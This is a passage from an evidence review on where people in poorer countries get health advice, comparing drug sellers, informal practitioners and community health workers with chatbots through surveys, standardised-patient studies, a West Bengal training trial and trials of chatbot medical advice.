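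Health and wellness was the largest topic in India, with 8.0% of conversations, and in Brazil, with 9.2%. It was among the top five in Pakistan. These shares are large for a product that people also use for homework, job applications and computer code, but the absolute numbers may be modest. The median Indian participant had 51 conversations in all, so at the average rate about four would have been on health, spread over months or years. Someone with small children could easily talk to the local chemist more often than that in a single winter.

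Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that these users treat ChatGPT as a first-line resource for health. Their records can't establish this, because a chat history doesn't show whether someone had already spoken to a pharmacist. In one conversation they describe, the user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does, which suggests the user had consulted a prescriber before ChatGPT.

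The same histories suggest that people may be telling ChatGPT some of what they tell friends. The researchers used software to label conversations in which users mainly shared feelings, personal circumstances or reflections. Among 449 long-term users, the share of such conversations was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three. But the label is unreliable. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about a third of the labelled conversations fit the description. Most of the rest were ordinary requests that included some personal detail, as people's questions to relatives also do.

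Two thirds of the participants were men, and all the participants were comfortable enough online to earn money from small paid tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state that the figures describe these people, not their countries' populations. Their data also leave out the assistants built into WhatsApp and search engines, where many people without a ChatGPT account may first use a chatbot.

Adem and Alhur (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence–assisted medical self-care and associated factors among undergraduate students*, surveyed 414 randomly chosen students at Arsi University in Ethiopia early in the year. Seventy per cent said they used AI for medical self-care, which the study defines as settling on a diagnosis or treatment without first consulting a health professional. Taken literally, this means most of the students had replaced a professional with AI at least once.

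Judging by their other answers, many of the students who said they practised AI self-care probably meant something much milder than treating themselves. About 63% of the students reported no illness in the previous 12 months, yet 72% of those students also said they practised AI self-care. About three quarters of the users mostly wanted general advice, and only 15% mostly wanted information on medicines.

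Among students who had gone to a health facility for their most recent illness, 80% used AI, compared with 58% of those who hadn't. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, their odds of using it were about two and a half times as high. This doesn't look like students simply replacing clinics with chatbots. A visit may leave a student with questions for a chatbot, or the chatbot may have suggested the visit, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which happened. AI use also didn't rise steadily with how often students visited clinics over the year. It was 77% among regular visitors, 56% among occasional visitors and 80% among those who never went. More than half the sample were studying health sciences, so they had unusually knowledgeable friends to ask.

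### GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda

University students and online workers differ greatly from the rural families GiveDirectly wants to reach. Its Rwandan pilot covers 832 people and 21,169 messages and other interactions between November 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 25 each, or one a week. The total includes voice notes, photographs and taps on menu buttons, so the number of questions is smaller. GiveDirectly's blog counts 832 users, but its forum post says it offered the chatbot to 832 people. It is unclear how popular the chatbot was without knowing how many people ignored the offer.

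GiveDirectly's staff expected people to ask how to spend the money, how to start a business and how the cash programme worked. People did, but they soon asked about other things too. The messages that GiveDirectly has translated from Kinyarwanda include "Why does my child cough at night?" and "My child is in trouble, what should I do?". One person asked how many neighbours to be cautious about. These are questions for a health worker, a grandmother or a close friend. GiveDirectly doesn't break the messages down by subject, though, so it isn't clear what share were about health.

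GiveDirectly's forum post says that use increased late at night, after farm work and once children were asleep. Its chart of the day marks three high points, at 11 in the morning, 3 in the afternoon and 9 in the evening. The blog's title, "The robots work at night", comes from a recipient in a focus group, but two of the three high points are in the daytime. The evening use fits the argument that chatbots help when every service has closed. At 11 in the morning the health centre is probably open, although a parent with a question about a cough may be in a field some distance away with no time to go. Some of these parents could also have asked a community health worker.

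The chatbot's weak Kinyarwanda and limited knowledge of village life restrict what it can take over. It may explain a night cough reasonably well, but it has more difficulty telling a mother which nearby clinic is open and has medicine in stock, which is a large part of what a local adviser knows. GiveDirectly is trying a specialist supplier, Proto, to improve the language. Local knowledge may take longer, since somebody would have to collect it.

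One commenter on the forum asked why these families weren't already using free chatbots. GiveDirectly replied that many had not owned a smartphone until the pilot, and that free chatbots handle their language poorly, particularly in voice notes. The point about smartphones seems slightly at odds with its statement that most recipients already used WhatsApp. New phones also complicate any before-and-after comparison. One recipient, Latifah, uses her phone to gather farm prices, send pictures to customers and ask about pregnancy and health. A phone also makes it easier to ring a sister or a health worker, so a family with a new one might ask more people for advice even if it never opened the chatbot.

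### Evidence that people ask each other less

Some studies have looked more directly at whether people stop asking each other, but they were set in offices, universities and the homes of blind people, and most were not about health. The only experiment among them, reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), gave 248 American office workers ten short scenarios each. In eight, the participant had used AI on a piece of work for a presentation due that day, and in the other two the participant had done the work without it. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback.

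Scores were 0.24 points lower on average when the scenario involved AI. This is a real but modest effect, roughly equivalent to one answer in four dropping by a point. The drop was 0.41 for brainstorming and 0.26 for checking a draft. For reassurance and for looking up facts it was 0.17 and 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. Scores were also 0.31 lower when the imagined exchange with the AI was private than when colleagues could see it.

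Participants were describing what they would do with imaginary colleagues, and they already used AI at work several times a week and broadly trusted it. Chow and colleagues also cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI reported seeking less help. That is closer to actual behaviour, but it can't show what caused the difference. The result for reassurance is interesting for health because a parent who rings her mother about a rash often wants to hear that it's nothing. If chatbots don't meet that need, parents may keep calling relatives. But asking a colleague to check slides is very different from asking a grandmother about a rash, and the estimate for reassurance was still negative.

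For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help from other students now often passed through AI. One woman who doesn't use AI said that when she asks friends for a push in the right direction, they send her code that ChatGPT wrote. Another student admitted to typing friends' questions into ChatGPT and passing back the answers, for which they thanked her warmly. A third told others she was struggling and got the reply "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead".

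The same thing could easily happen in families. A man with back pain asks his niece, a nursing student, and she pastes his question into a chatbot. He would tell a pollster, truthfully, that he had asked a relative, so polls that count whom people ask will miss this change. It could be good or bad for him, depending on whether his niece reads the answer before she forwards it.

Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their student community, such as isolation or online class groups falling quiet. Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal, and people may notice a decline in others more readily than in themselves. One student complained that his friends had stopped bringing him questions, but told the interviewer that his own habits had changed "only a little bit".

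Blind people are perhaps the closest parallel to health advice in families, because many depend on relatives for small daily favours. For *More Than Just Access* (2026), Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans, most of whom used AI tools often. The interviewees said they asked friends and family less for routine help, such as reading a label or describing a picture, and were glad not to impose. They were describing their own behaviour, but nobody counted their requests before and after.

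The participants reserved certain subjects for people, including medical information, money and finding their way safely. But Dey and colleagues point out that this only works if the person can tell in advance which questions will matter. A blind man knows that a bank letter is important before anyone reads it to him, but a parent often doesn't know whether a child's cough is serious and asks in order to find out.

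### What a count of lost visits would have to measure

None of these studies counts the visits or questions that drug sellers and community health workers have lost to chatbots. The most convincing way to count them would be to offer a chatbot in randomly chosen villages but not in others, then ask households in both groups about every illness in the previous two weeks, including those for which nobody sought advice. Leaving those out would hide the cases where a chatbot widens access most.

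Suppose interviewers recorded 100 illnesses in each group, and the answers came out like this. The numbers are invented.

| Whom the household asked | Villages without the chatbot | Villages with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A drug seller | 40 | 34 |
| A relative | 30 | 28 |
| Only the chatbot | 0 | 16 |
| Nobody | 30 | 22 |

Sixteen households relied on the chatbot alone. The simplest reading is that eight of them would otherwise have asked nobody, six a seller and two a relative. Half of the apparent switching would then be people getting advice they would have gone without. This reading could be wrong, because a chatbot also sends people to shops. If it had sent three households to buy rehydration salts and they had talked to the seller there, nine rather than six households would have stopped asking a seller, and the three new customers would hide part of the loss. Interviewers would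 therefore need to ask in what order people consulted each source and why they went to it.

A real study would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 34%, researchers would need about 1,000 illnesses in each group. They would need still more because neighbours tend to behave alike. Studying rarer advisers, such as a health worker whom only one family in twenty consults, would take a far bigger sample.

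Researchers also need to define a visit carefully. A customer who asks for a named painkiller hasn't consulted the seller, so observers in shops would need to record whether the two discussed the illness. An ASHA calls on families whether or not they own a phone, so the number of her visits might not change even if women stopped saving up questions for her. Interviewers would also have to ask whether the seller or relative had consulted a chatbot before answering. Otherwise, they would record the niece with the nursing textbook as an unchanged source of human advice even if she now used a chatbot.

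GiveDirectly is well placed to collect some of this because it has already launched a similar pilot in Malawi. At little cost, it could add a few questions about each household's last illness to its planned comparison of cash with and without the chatbot, provided that the cash-only group also had smartphones.

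## How good the advice of drug sellers and untrained practitioners is

If customers turn from drug sellers to chatbots, what they lose depends on how good the sellers' advice was. To find out, researchers send actors, known as standardised patients, into shops and clinics and record what happens. This is more reliable than asking sellers what they advise, because people tend to describe their work at its best.

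### How an actor's visit works

Researchers begin by choosing an illness and writing a script for actors. Tuberculosis, an infection that usually affects the lungs, is a common choice because it often starts as an ordinary cough. In *Use of standardised patients to assess tuberculosis case management by private pharmacies* (Svadzian, Daniels and colleagues, 2023), actors told the pharmacist, "Sir, I have cough and fever that is not getting better," and asked for medicine. They mentioned a poor appetite and loose clothes only if the pharmacist asked, so a pharmacist who asked nothing missed some of the best clues.

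The researchers also list the questions and examinations a competent adviser would cover, and the actor reports afterwards how many the adviser covered. In the tuberculosis studies, the actors answered a questionnaire within an hour of leaving the shop, before they could forget much.

Before any visit, the researchers decide what counts as correct treatment. For the tuberculosis script, the ideal response is to send the patient to a clinic or doctor without selling antibiotics or steroids. Das and colleagues set an easier standard in their West Bengal trial, which used three scripts. For chest pain that suggested heart trouble, a provider passed by giving aspirin or a referral. For asthma, an inhaler, a corticosteroid or a referral was enough. For a child at home with diarrhoea, the provider had to ask to see the child or recommend oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap powder mixed with water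 to replace lost fluid and salts. A provider could pass while also selling useless drugs, so the researchers separately counted visits that ended in the right treatment and nothing else.

The actors have to be convincing. Svadzian and colleagues recruited theirs from low-income parts of the same city, far enough from the shops that nobody would recognise them. During rehearsals in real pharmacies, a supervisor stood nearby, pretending to buy something like toothpaste, and corrected the actor afterwards. In West Bengal, 16 actors trained for 150 hours, and no provider challenged any of them.

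An exam measures what a provider knows, but providers don't always use what they know. Written records contain only what the provider chose to write down, and many small shops presumably write down nothing. An observer in the room can see more, but providers may behave better when watched, and the observer doesn't know what is really wrong with the patient. When an actor poses as a patient, the researchers know the right answer in advance, and they can present an identical case to a shopkeeper and a doctor and type the same script into a chatbot.

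Actors posing as patients can only fake illnesses that need no visible signs, and they avoid injections. They are also strangers who come once, so their visits don't show how well a practitioner cares for a family after treating it for ten years. Das and colleagues add that their actors may have seemed better educated than the average villager.

### What happened to the actors

Most of these studies come from India. All figures in the table are shares of visits, and those for West Bengal come from Das and colleagues.

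| Who advised, and on what | Correct treatment | Referred | Given antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal providers without the training course, West Bengal: chest pain, asthma, child diarrhoea | 52% | 29% (chest pain and asthma only) | 33% (chest pain and asthma only) |
| Public clinics, West Bengal: the same cases | 67% | 18% (chest pain and asthma only) | 64% (chest pain and asthma only) |
| Pharmacies, three Indian cities: tuberculosis symptoms | 13% | 16% | 37% |
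| The same pharmacies: a positive tuberculosis test | 62% | 67% | 16% |

The 52% for village practitioners and the 13% for pharmacists can't be compared directly because the standards differ. On the stricter measure in West Bengal, informal providers gave patients with these complaints the right treatment and nothing else in 11% of cases, and public clinics did so in 9%.

Public doctors did better on the easier measure, but the 15-point difference could be chance, because the study villages had only 11 public clinics, which received 33 visits in total. The difference in antibiotics is too large to be chance. Public doctors spent 1.7 minutes with each actor and covered 20% of the checklist, while informal providers spent about twice as long and covered 27%. The public doctors probably got more cases right because they knew more, even though they made less effort.

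However, informal providers made the worst mistakes, which may matter more than average performance to a patient with a failing heart. Three doctors at a teaching hospital in Kolkata graded the treatments without knowing who had given them, and put 14% of the informal providers' treatments in the lowest grade but none of the public clinics'.

*Use of standardised patients to assess antibiotic dispensing for tuberculosis by pharmacies* (Satyanarayana, Kwan and colleagues, 2016) reports how staff at 622 pharmacies in Delhi, Mumbai and Patna responded to actors posing as patients. The researchers planned two visits to each pharmacy. In the first script, the actor reported only a cough and a fever. In the second, the actor also showed a laboratory report positive for tuberculosis without seeming to understand it. Staff were four times as likely to refer the actor with the report. Most could act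 on a diagnosis, but few sent a patient for a test because of symptoms alone, and they sold the undiagnosed actor two medicines on average.

No pharmacy sold either actor tuberculosis drugs, which eased one worry about drug resistance. But 8% sold the undiagnosed actor a steroid and 10% a fluoroquinolone, a class of antibiotic. Either can relieve tuberculosis symptoms for a while, leading the patient to put off a test. An Indian tuberculosis patient sees three providers on average and waits 55 days before starting treatment, according to earlier research that Svadzian and colleagues cite.

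Svadzian and colleagues returned to Patna in 2019, expecting some improvement after several programmes had tried to involve pharmacists in tuberculosis care. They revisited 92% of the same shops and found that referrals, across both scripts, had fallen from 43% of visits to 27%. Ideal management fell from 39% to 19%. They did not set out to explain the decline, but it is a reason not to assume that pharmacies' advice improves on its own.

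Diarrhoea, Pakenham-Walsh's example of what chatbots could correct, is also treated badly. For *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2024), Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues sent actors to more than 2,000 providers in 253 towns in the Indian states of Karnataka and Bihar. When an actor described a two-year-old with diarrhoea and expressed no preference about treatment, 28% of providers gave or prescribed ORS. In an earlier study in Bihar, none of the 340 providers treated the actor's case correctly, according to *Management of childhood diarrhea among private providers in Uttar Pradesh, India*.

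The evidence from African drug shops is similar. For *Antibiotic dispensing practices during COVID-19 and implications for antimicrobial resistance (AMR)* (2023), Olamijuwon, Konje and colleagues sent people who claimed to have a fever, a cough and a sore throat to 440 drug shops in Mbarara, Uganda, and 415 accredited drug outlets in Mwanza, Tanzania, in June and July 2021. Running one of the Tanzanian outlets requires a five-week course, while managing a Ugandan drug shop requires at least two years of health training or a health-related qualification.

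In Uganda, 88% of the drug shops sold the visitor a medicine, 35% suggested it might be COVID-19 and 28% advised a test. In Tanzania, 85% of the accredited outlets sold something, but only 4% mentioned COVID-19 and under 1% advised a test. The Tanzanian government had played down the virus until early that year, so some sellers may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Only 11% of the Ugandan drug shops and 3% of the Tanzanian outlets asked whether the visitor had a prescription, although most of the medicines they sold required one.

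If the seller offered no drug, the visitors in this study asked why they couldn't have amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and they tried to buy only a few days' worth. The sales figures therefore partly reflect how sellers respond to insistent customers. This is fairly realistic, since many customers in the Nigerian shops had already settled on a drug. The sellers had also received leaflets announcing such a survey, so ordinary customers may fare worse. Pharmacies followed the rules on antibiotics only slightly better than the small shops did, and the person named on a pharmacy's licence isn't always the one behind the counter.

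### Knowing what to do and doing it

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these advisers' mistakes. Researchers in Delhi and rural China returned to the same providers some weeks after the actors' visits and described a hypothetical patient with the same tuberculosis symptoms. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that the Delhi providers were 62 percentage points more likely to choose a chest X-ray or sputum test for the hypothetical patient than for the actor. In China the difference was 47 points. In both places, providers also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they said they would give.

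This difference is called the know-do gap. Here it was 62 points, so at least about six in ten of the Delhi providers knew that the patient needed a test and didn't arrange one.

Providers' realism may explain some of the gap. According to *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, the researchers told providers that the hypothetical patient would follow any instruction. A real villager with a cough may refuse to travel for an X-ray, and a provider who has heard many refusals may stop suggesting it. But this doesn't explain the extra medicines.

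Workers who don't live on sales also fail to do some of what they know they should. Among Ethiopian community health workers, 84% knew to ask whether a sick child had diarrhoea, but only 41% did ask, according to *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*. For pneumonia, 36% knew the signs well and 20% checked for them properly, so lack of knowledge was a larger problem than failure to act on it. Better information could help the workers who didn't know the signs, but it would do much less for the Delhi providers.

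### Money, and what sellers think customers want

The most obvious reason to give people medicines they don't need is to make money selling them. Patients of informal providers in West Bengal pay one price for the consultation and drugs. Of these providers, 97% dispense at least some drugs themselves, and they directly supplied 83% of the medicines their patients received. A provider who gives good advice but no drugs has little to charge for. Western countries typically deal with this by barring family doctors from profiting from drug sales.

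Patients may also expect the tablets. Abhijit Banerjee, who co-wrote the trial, told Asian Scientist (*Training Informal Healthcare Providers In India*, 2016) that patients in India want drugs and feel "cheated" if they don't get any. They also seem willing to pay for them. *Of quacks and crooks* (Brookings), by another of the trial's authors, says that providers who give more unnecessary medicines can charge more.

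The public clinics don't fit this explanation well, because their doctors gave out more unnecessary medicines than the informal providers did. Das and colleagues suggest that patients' demand, real or imagined, may be one reason. Village practitioners may also be copying doctors. *Understanding Internal and External Drivers Influencing the Prescribing Behaviour*, a study in rural India, reports that these practitioners learn by working in doctors' clinics or following doctors' prescriptions, and that 75% of their own prescriptions include an antibiotic.

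The best test of these explanations is the diarrhoea experiment by Wagner and colleagues. They randomly assigned their actors to say they preferred ORS, to say they preferred antibiotics, or to express no preference. Some of those with no preference also said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from the recommendation. The researchers also gave every provider in half the towns a six-week supply of ORS, to test whether shortages were the problem.

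When patients asked for oral rehydration salts (ORS), the share of providers who gave or prescribed them rose from 28% to 55%. Removing the profit incentive made no difference on average, though it raised the share by 9 points at pharmacies. Supplying ORS for free raised it by 7 points. Providers thought only 18% of their patients wanted ORS, but in household surveys people chose it more often than any other treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misunderstanding explains 42% of the failure to give ORS, while lack of stock explains 6% and profit 5%, leaving nearly half unexplained.

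This is strong evidence against blaming everything on greed, but the headline results measure whether a child got ORS, and a seller can provide ORS and then add an antibiotic at a profit. Parents who want ORS may also be pleased to get an antibiotic. In a survey of people looking after young children in India, 62% ranked antibiotics as the strongest medicine for diarrhoea and 23% ranked ORS first (Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley, 2013, *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*).

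The experiment also suggests that a chatbot could help without replacing anyone. A parent who learns from a chatbot that a child with diarrhoea needs ORS can ask for it at the usual shop, and the seller is then much more likely to provide it. But if the chatbot's answer named an antibiotic, the parent could ask for and receive that instead.

### The West Bengal training trial

The Liver Foundation, a public health organisation in West Bengal, thought that informal providers could learn to do better. In 2012 it invited 360 of them, from 203 villages in Birbhum district, to take a free course. The 304 who were interested entered a trial, in which a random half started the course in January 2013 and the others had to wait until the evaluation was over.

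The course had 72 sessions, two a week for nine months, for a total of 150 hours. Doctors with long experience of rural work taught it in Bengali. They covered anatomy, common illnesses, first aid and when to send a patient to hospital. One of their stated aims was to reduce the use of unnecessary medicines and antibiotics. Trainees got a meal and $1.30 for travel at each session. The foundation gave out no certificates and told trainees not to think of themselves as doctors.

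Three to six months after the course ended, actors began visiting both groups. The teachers hadn't known which illnesses the researchers would choose, so they couldn't tailor the course to them. The actors didn't know which providers had taken the course, and the providers didn't know the actors were coming.

Trained providers covered 31% of the checklist, against 27% for the others. They treated 60% of cases correctly, against 52%. The likely range for the improvement in correct treatment is from almost nothing to about 15 points, so the trial shows that the course helped, but not precisely how much. The share of treatments that the Kolkata doctors graded as average or better rose from 11% to 17%. Observers who spent a day in each clinic also saw trained providers ask real patients 13% more of the recommended questions and do 18% more of the recommended examinations.

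The course did not change how often providers gave unnecessary medicines. In both groups, about 70% of visits ended with at least one, and about 48% ended with an antibiotic. Das and colleagues think this is because providers earn their living from the medicines they sell, so adding aspirin or ORS costs them little, but dropping the other drugs would cut their income.

The average session drew only 56% of the trainees, and fewer came when they lived far away or when it rained. Das and colleagues estimate that perfect attendance would have raised correct treatment by 13 points, almost closing the gap with the public doctors. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the benefit grows steadily with attendance. In the trial, providers who attended less than 40% of the sessions did no better than the untrained group, and those who attended most may have been more motivated to begin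 with.

The course cost $175 per trainee. Trained providers saw roughly one or two more patients a day and didn't change their prices, so Das and colleagues calculate that the extra income would cover the cost in 66 to 210 working days. They didn't measure whether patients got healthier, and nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

### The case against training them

The Indian Medical Association argues that courses like this make an illegal trade respectable. In 2016 the president of its Kolkata branch compared them to "teaching burglars how to steal more effectively". A critic quoted in PRI's *One man's quest to train India's many quack doctors* (2016) objected to "allowing quacks, by giving a short course, to experiment" on people. The state of Andhra Pradesh began a large training programme in 2009 and ended it in 2012 under pressure from the association. The chairman of the state's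 medical council predicted that practitioners who already broke the rules would break them more after training.

The trial is good evidence against that prediction, since Das and colleagues found no sign that trained providers broke more rules or treated patients worse. Trained providers improved or stayed the same on every measure, and public doctors did worse than them on the measures that stayed the same, such as antibiotic use. An organiser told The Hindu that the programme would teach practitioners to call themselves health-care workers.

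The objection is harder to answer for patients who might otherwise have seen a doctor. Trainees received no certificates, but some told their patients that they were closing two days a week to attend a course, which may have made people trust them more. But trained providers gained no patients in villages that had a public clinic. The extra patients must have come from other informal providers, or have been existing patients who came back more often. There were only 11 public clinics for 203 villages, so few doctors could have lost patients, and the result might be different in a town with many doctors.

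The trial can't show whether a government that trains informal providers will lose interest in replacing them with doctors, which is a political question. The cost of replacing them is discouraging, though. Das and colleagues estimate that training 360 providers every year would cost about as much as the salaries of 11 more public doctors. They also cite attempts in two other states to get public doctors and nurses to turn up for work. Both met resistance from staff and reluctance from officials.

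### What West Bengal did next

West Bengal scaled up the training. In November 2015, after the trial's fieldwork but before its publication, the state government decided to train informal practitioners through its nursing schools and bring them into the health system as Village Health Workers, according to the Institute of Development Studies (2018). An order followed in 2016, and J-PAL's *Training Informal Healthcare Providers to Improve the Quality of Care in India* describes a plan to train a first batch of 2,000 in 2017.

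Open's *How to Become a Qualified Quack* reports that the state's version of the course would last six months, instead of nine as in the trial, and that nurses would teach it. Nurses may teach just as well, but a third less time could easily mean a smaller effect. But the state also planned 33 centres, and shorter journeys should improve attendance, which was the trial's main weakness. The state would have to send out actors again to learn which of these changes mattered more.

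Research since 2016 gives little reason to expect training alone to be enough. *Medication safety in older adults in India* (August 2026) includes a review of 38 attempts, most involving training, to improve the work of informal providers in poorer countries. Most reported some improvement, and about a quarter found no clear benefit or some harm. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low and concludes that training without measures such as supervision is unlikely to suffice. *Rule-Breaking and Rulemaking*, a December 2025 study, cites repeated findings of inappropriate antibiotic dispensing by local providers in West Bengal, many of them informally trained, and says that community expectations strongly influence them.

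Thapa, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of WHO AWaRe Antibiotic Handbook training on antibiotics prescribing knowledge*, piloted a course on antibiotics for private providers in Patna, including informal ones, and tested them with written cases before and after. If Patna's providers are like Delhi's, higher scores wouldn't show that their patients go home with fewer antibiotics.

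## How good chatbot advice is when ordinary people use it

A chatbot, like a health provider in Patna, can do well on written cases and still leave patients no better off. The provider often falls short because he profits from the drugs he sells or gives patients what he thinks they want. A chatbot earns nothing from antibiotics, but it has only the information the person types, and the person then has to find the useful part of a long reply.

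### The Oxford trial

The best test of this so far is a University of Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing its design and main analysis in advance so that they couldn't easily adjust either to suit the results.

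Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. There were five options, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors read the scenarios without seeing those answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario contained unimportant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

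Bean and colleagues assigned the participants at random to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each person took up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

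| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | a little under half | about the same as chatbot users |

"A little under half" is an estimate based on the finding that this group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

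The second column matters more to a parent deciding whether to leave for the hospital. The chatbots made no detectable difference to that decision. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the illness was. On a website about the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming the condition, but not for deciding what to do.

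Doing no better than a search engine is a poor result, because searching may not help people decide when to seek care. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) reports on 5,000 American adults who judged a written case before and after searching the internet. They became slightly better at naming the illness but no better at judging its urgency. If the same was true in Britain, the 2024 chatbots may have added little to people's own judgement.

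None of the participants was ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms and had less reason to question the chatbot closely than someone in pain. A frightened parent might ask more questions, or describe a child's symptoms less clearly than the written scenario did.

### Where the conversations broke down

In the trial, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants named one in their final answers less than 35% of the time. The success rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points when the models worked from conversations instead of the full scenario, and by at least 34 more between the chatbot's suggestions and participants' answers.

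The first loss came largely from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Two people described the same bleed on the brain in similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had", Andrew Bean told Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, and a doctor would have asked the second how bad the headache was.

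The second, more surprising loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and participants had to do most of the judging themselves. They listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

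Some of the other mistakes are odd. One conversation included part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In others, the model focused on a single minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions, a clever method that most people probably don't use when they feel unwell.

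Chatbots still give poorly organised replies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how clearly chatbots advise patients on whether to seek care, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." The chatbot should ask for more detail, and it does, but only at the end of a reply full of relevant medical information, where a dizzy person may not see the question.

Developers can't easily find these problems without recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tested the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. They also had a second chatbot play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time, more often than real people did, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people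 would find hard.

### Two tests with actors

The researchers in the previous section studied Indian pharmacies by sending in actors with a script. In *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the same method to test ChatGPT in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Their actors told ChatGPT to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country, then presented nine illnesses three times each, for a total of 27 consultations.

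ChatGPT named the right illness in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and recommended a suitable medicine in 22. But in 23 cases (85%) it also recommended at least one unnecessary or harmful medicine. Si and colleagues compare this with earlier studies, in which primary care providers in countries such as China, India and Kenya reached the right diagnosis in 12% to 52% of visits and gave unnecessary or harmful medicines in 28% to 64%.

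The sample is very small, so the true rate could easily be 55% or 85% rather than 74%. *Quality and Accountability of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Healthcare* (2024), a working-paper version, gives results for each illness, which are more worrying than the average. All seven misdiagnosed cases were infections. GPT-3.5 never identified tuberculosis or the child's diarrhoea, though it recommended a suitable medicine for the diarrhoea in two of three attempts. Indian providers also handled both illnesses badly, and diarrhoea is the first illness Pakenham-Walsh hopes chatbots will help with.

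Yafei Si later led a test of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. According to UNSW (2025), the Australian university where Si works, ERNIE Bot diagnosed 77.3% of cases correctly and prescribed the correct medicine in 94.3%. It also recommended inappropriate medicines in 57.8% of consultations and unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9%. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 showed a similar pattern of accuracy and overtreatment.

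These chatbots over-treated even though they weren't selling anything, which complicates the idea that providers over-treat because they profit from it. They may have learned this from text in which doctors over-treat, or it may come from a tendency to be thorough.

Actors in these studies answer every question correctly from a script, so the results are closer to the first three rows of the Oxford table than to the fourth. They probably overstate how well chatbots work for ordinary patients.

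### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had asked it 960 questions. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Newspapers and other researchers have often repeated this figure, and it needs some explanation.

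The researchers wrote 60 cases, some with only symptoms and others with measurements such as blood tests as well. They sent each case to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble reaching care, and whether a friend or relative had already offered an opinion. ChatGPT Health, running on GPT-5-mini, had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three doctors had already agreed on the correct letters.

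Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies: two asthma attacks and two cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health was given 16 versions of each, and in 33 of its 64 replies it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of those 33 replies, 28 were about asthma. In its explanations, the model mentioned a warning sign, such as rising carbon dioxide, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn main artery, it missed no emergencies in 128 replies.

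The 52% failure rate comes from two illnesses, and mainly from one, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The chatbot also rated 65% of the mildest cases as more urgent than they were, mostly by suggesting an appointment within the next few weeks, but it never sent any of them to the emergency department.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much it mattered that models had to answer with one of four letters. They ran the same 60 cases through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, which banned clarifying questions, the six models underrated the four emergencies 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the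 models reply freely, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but required a single letter.

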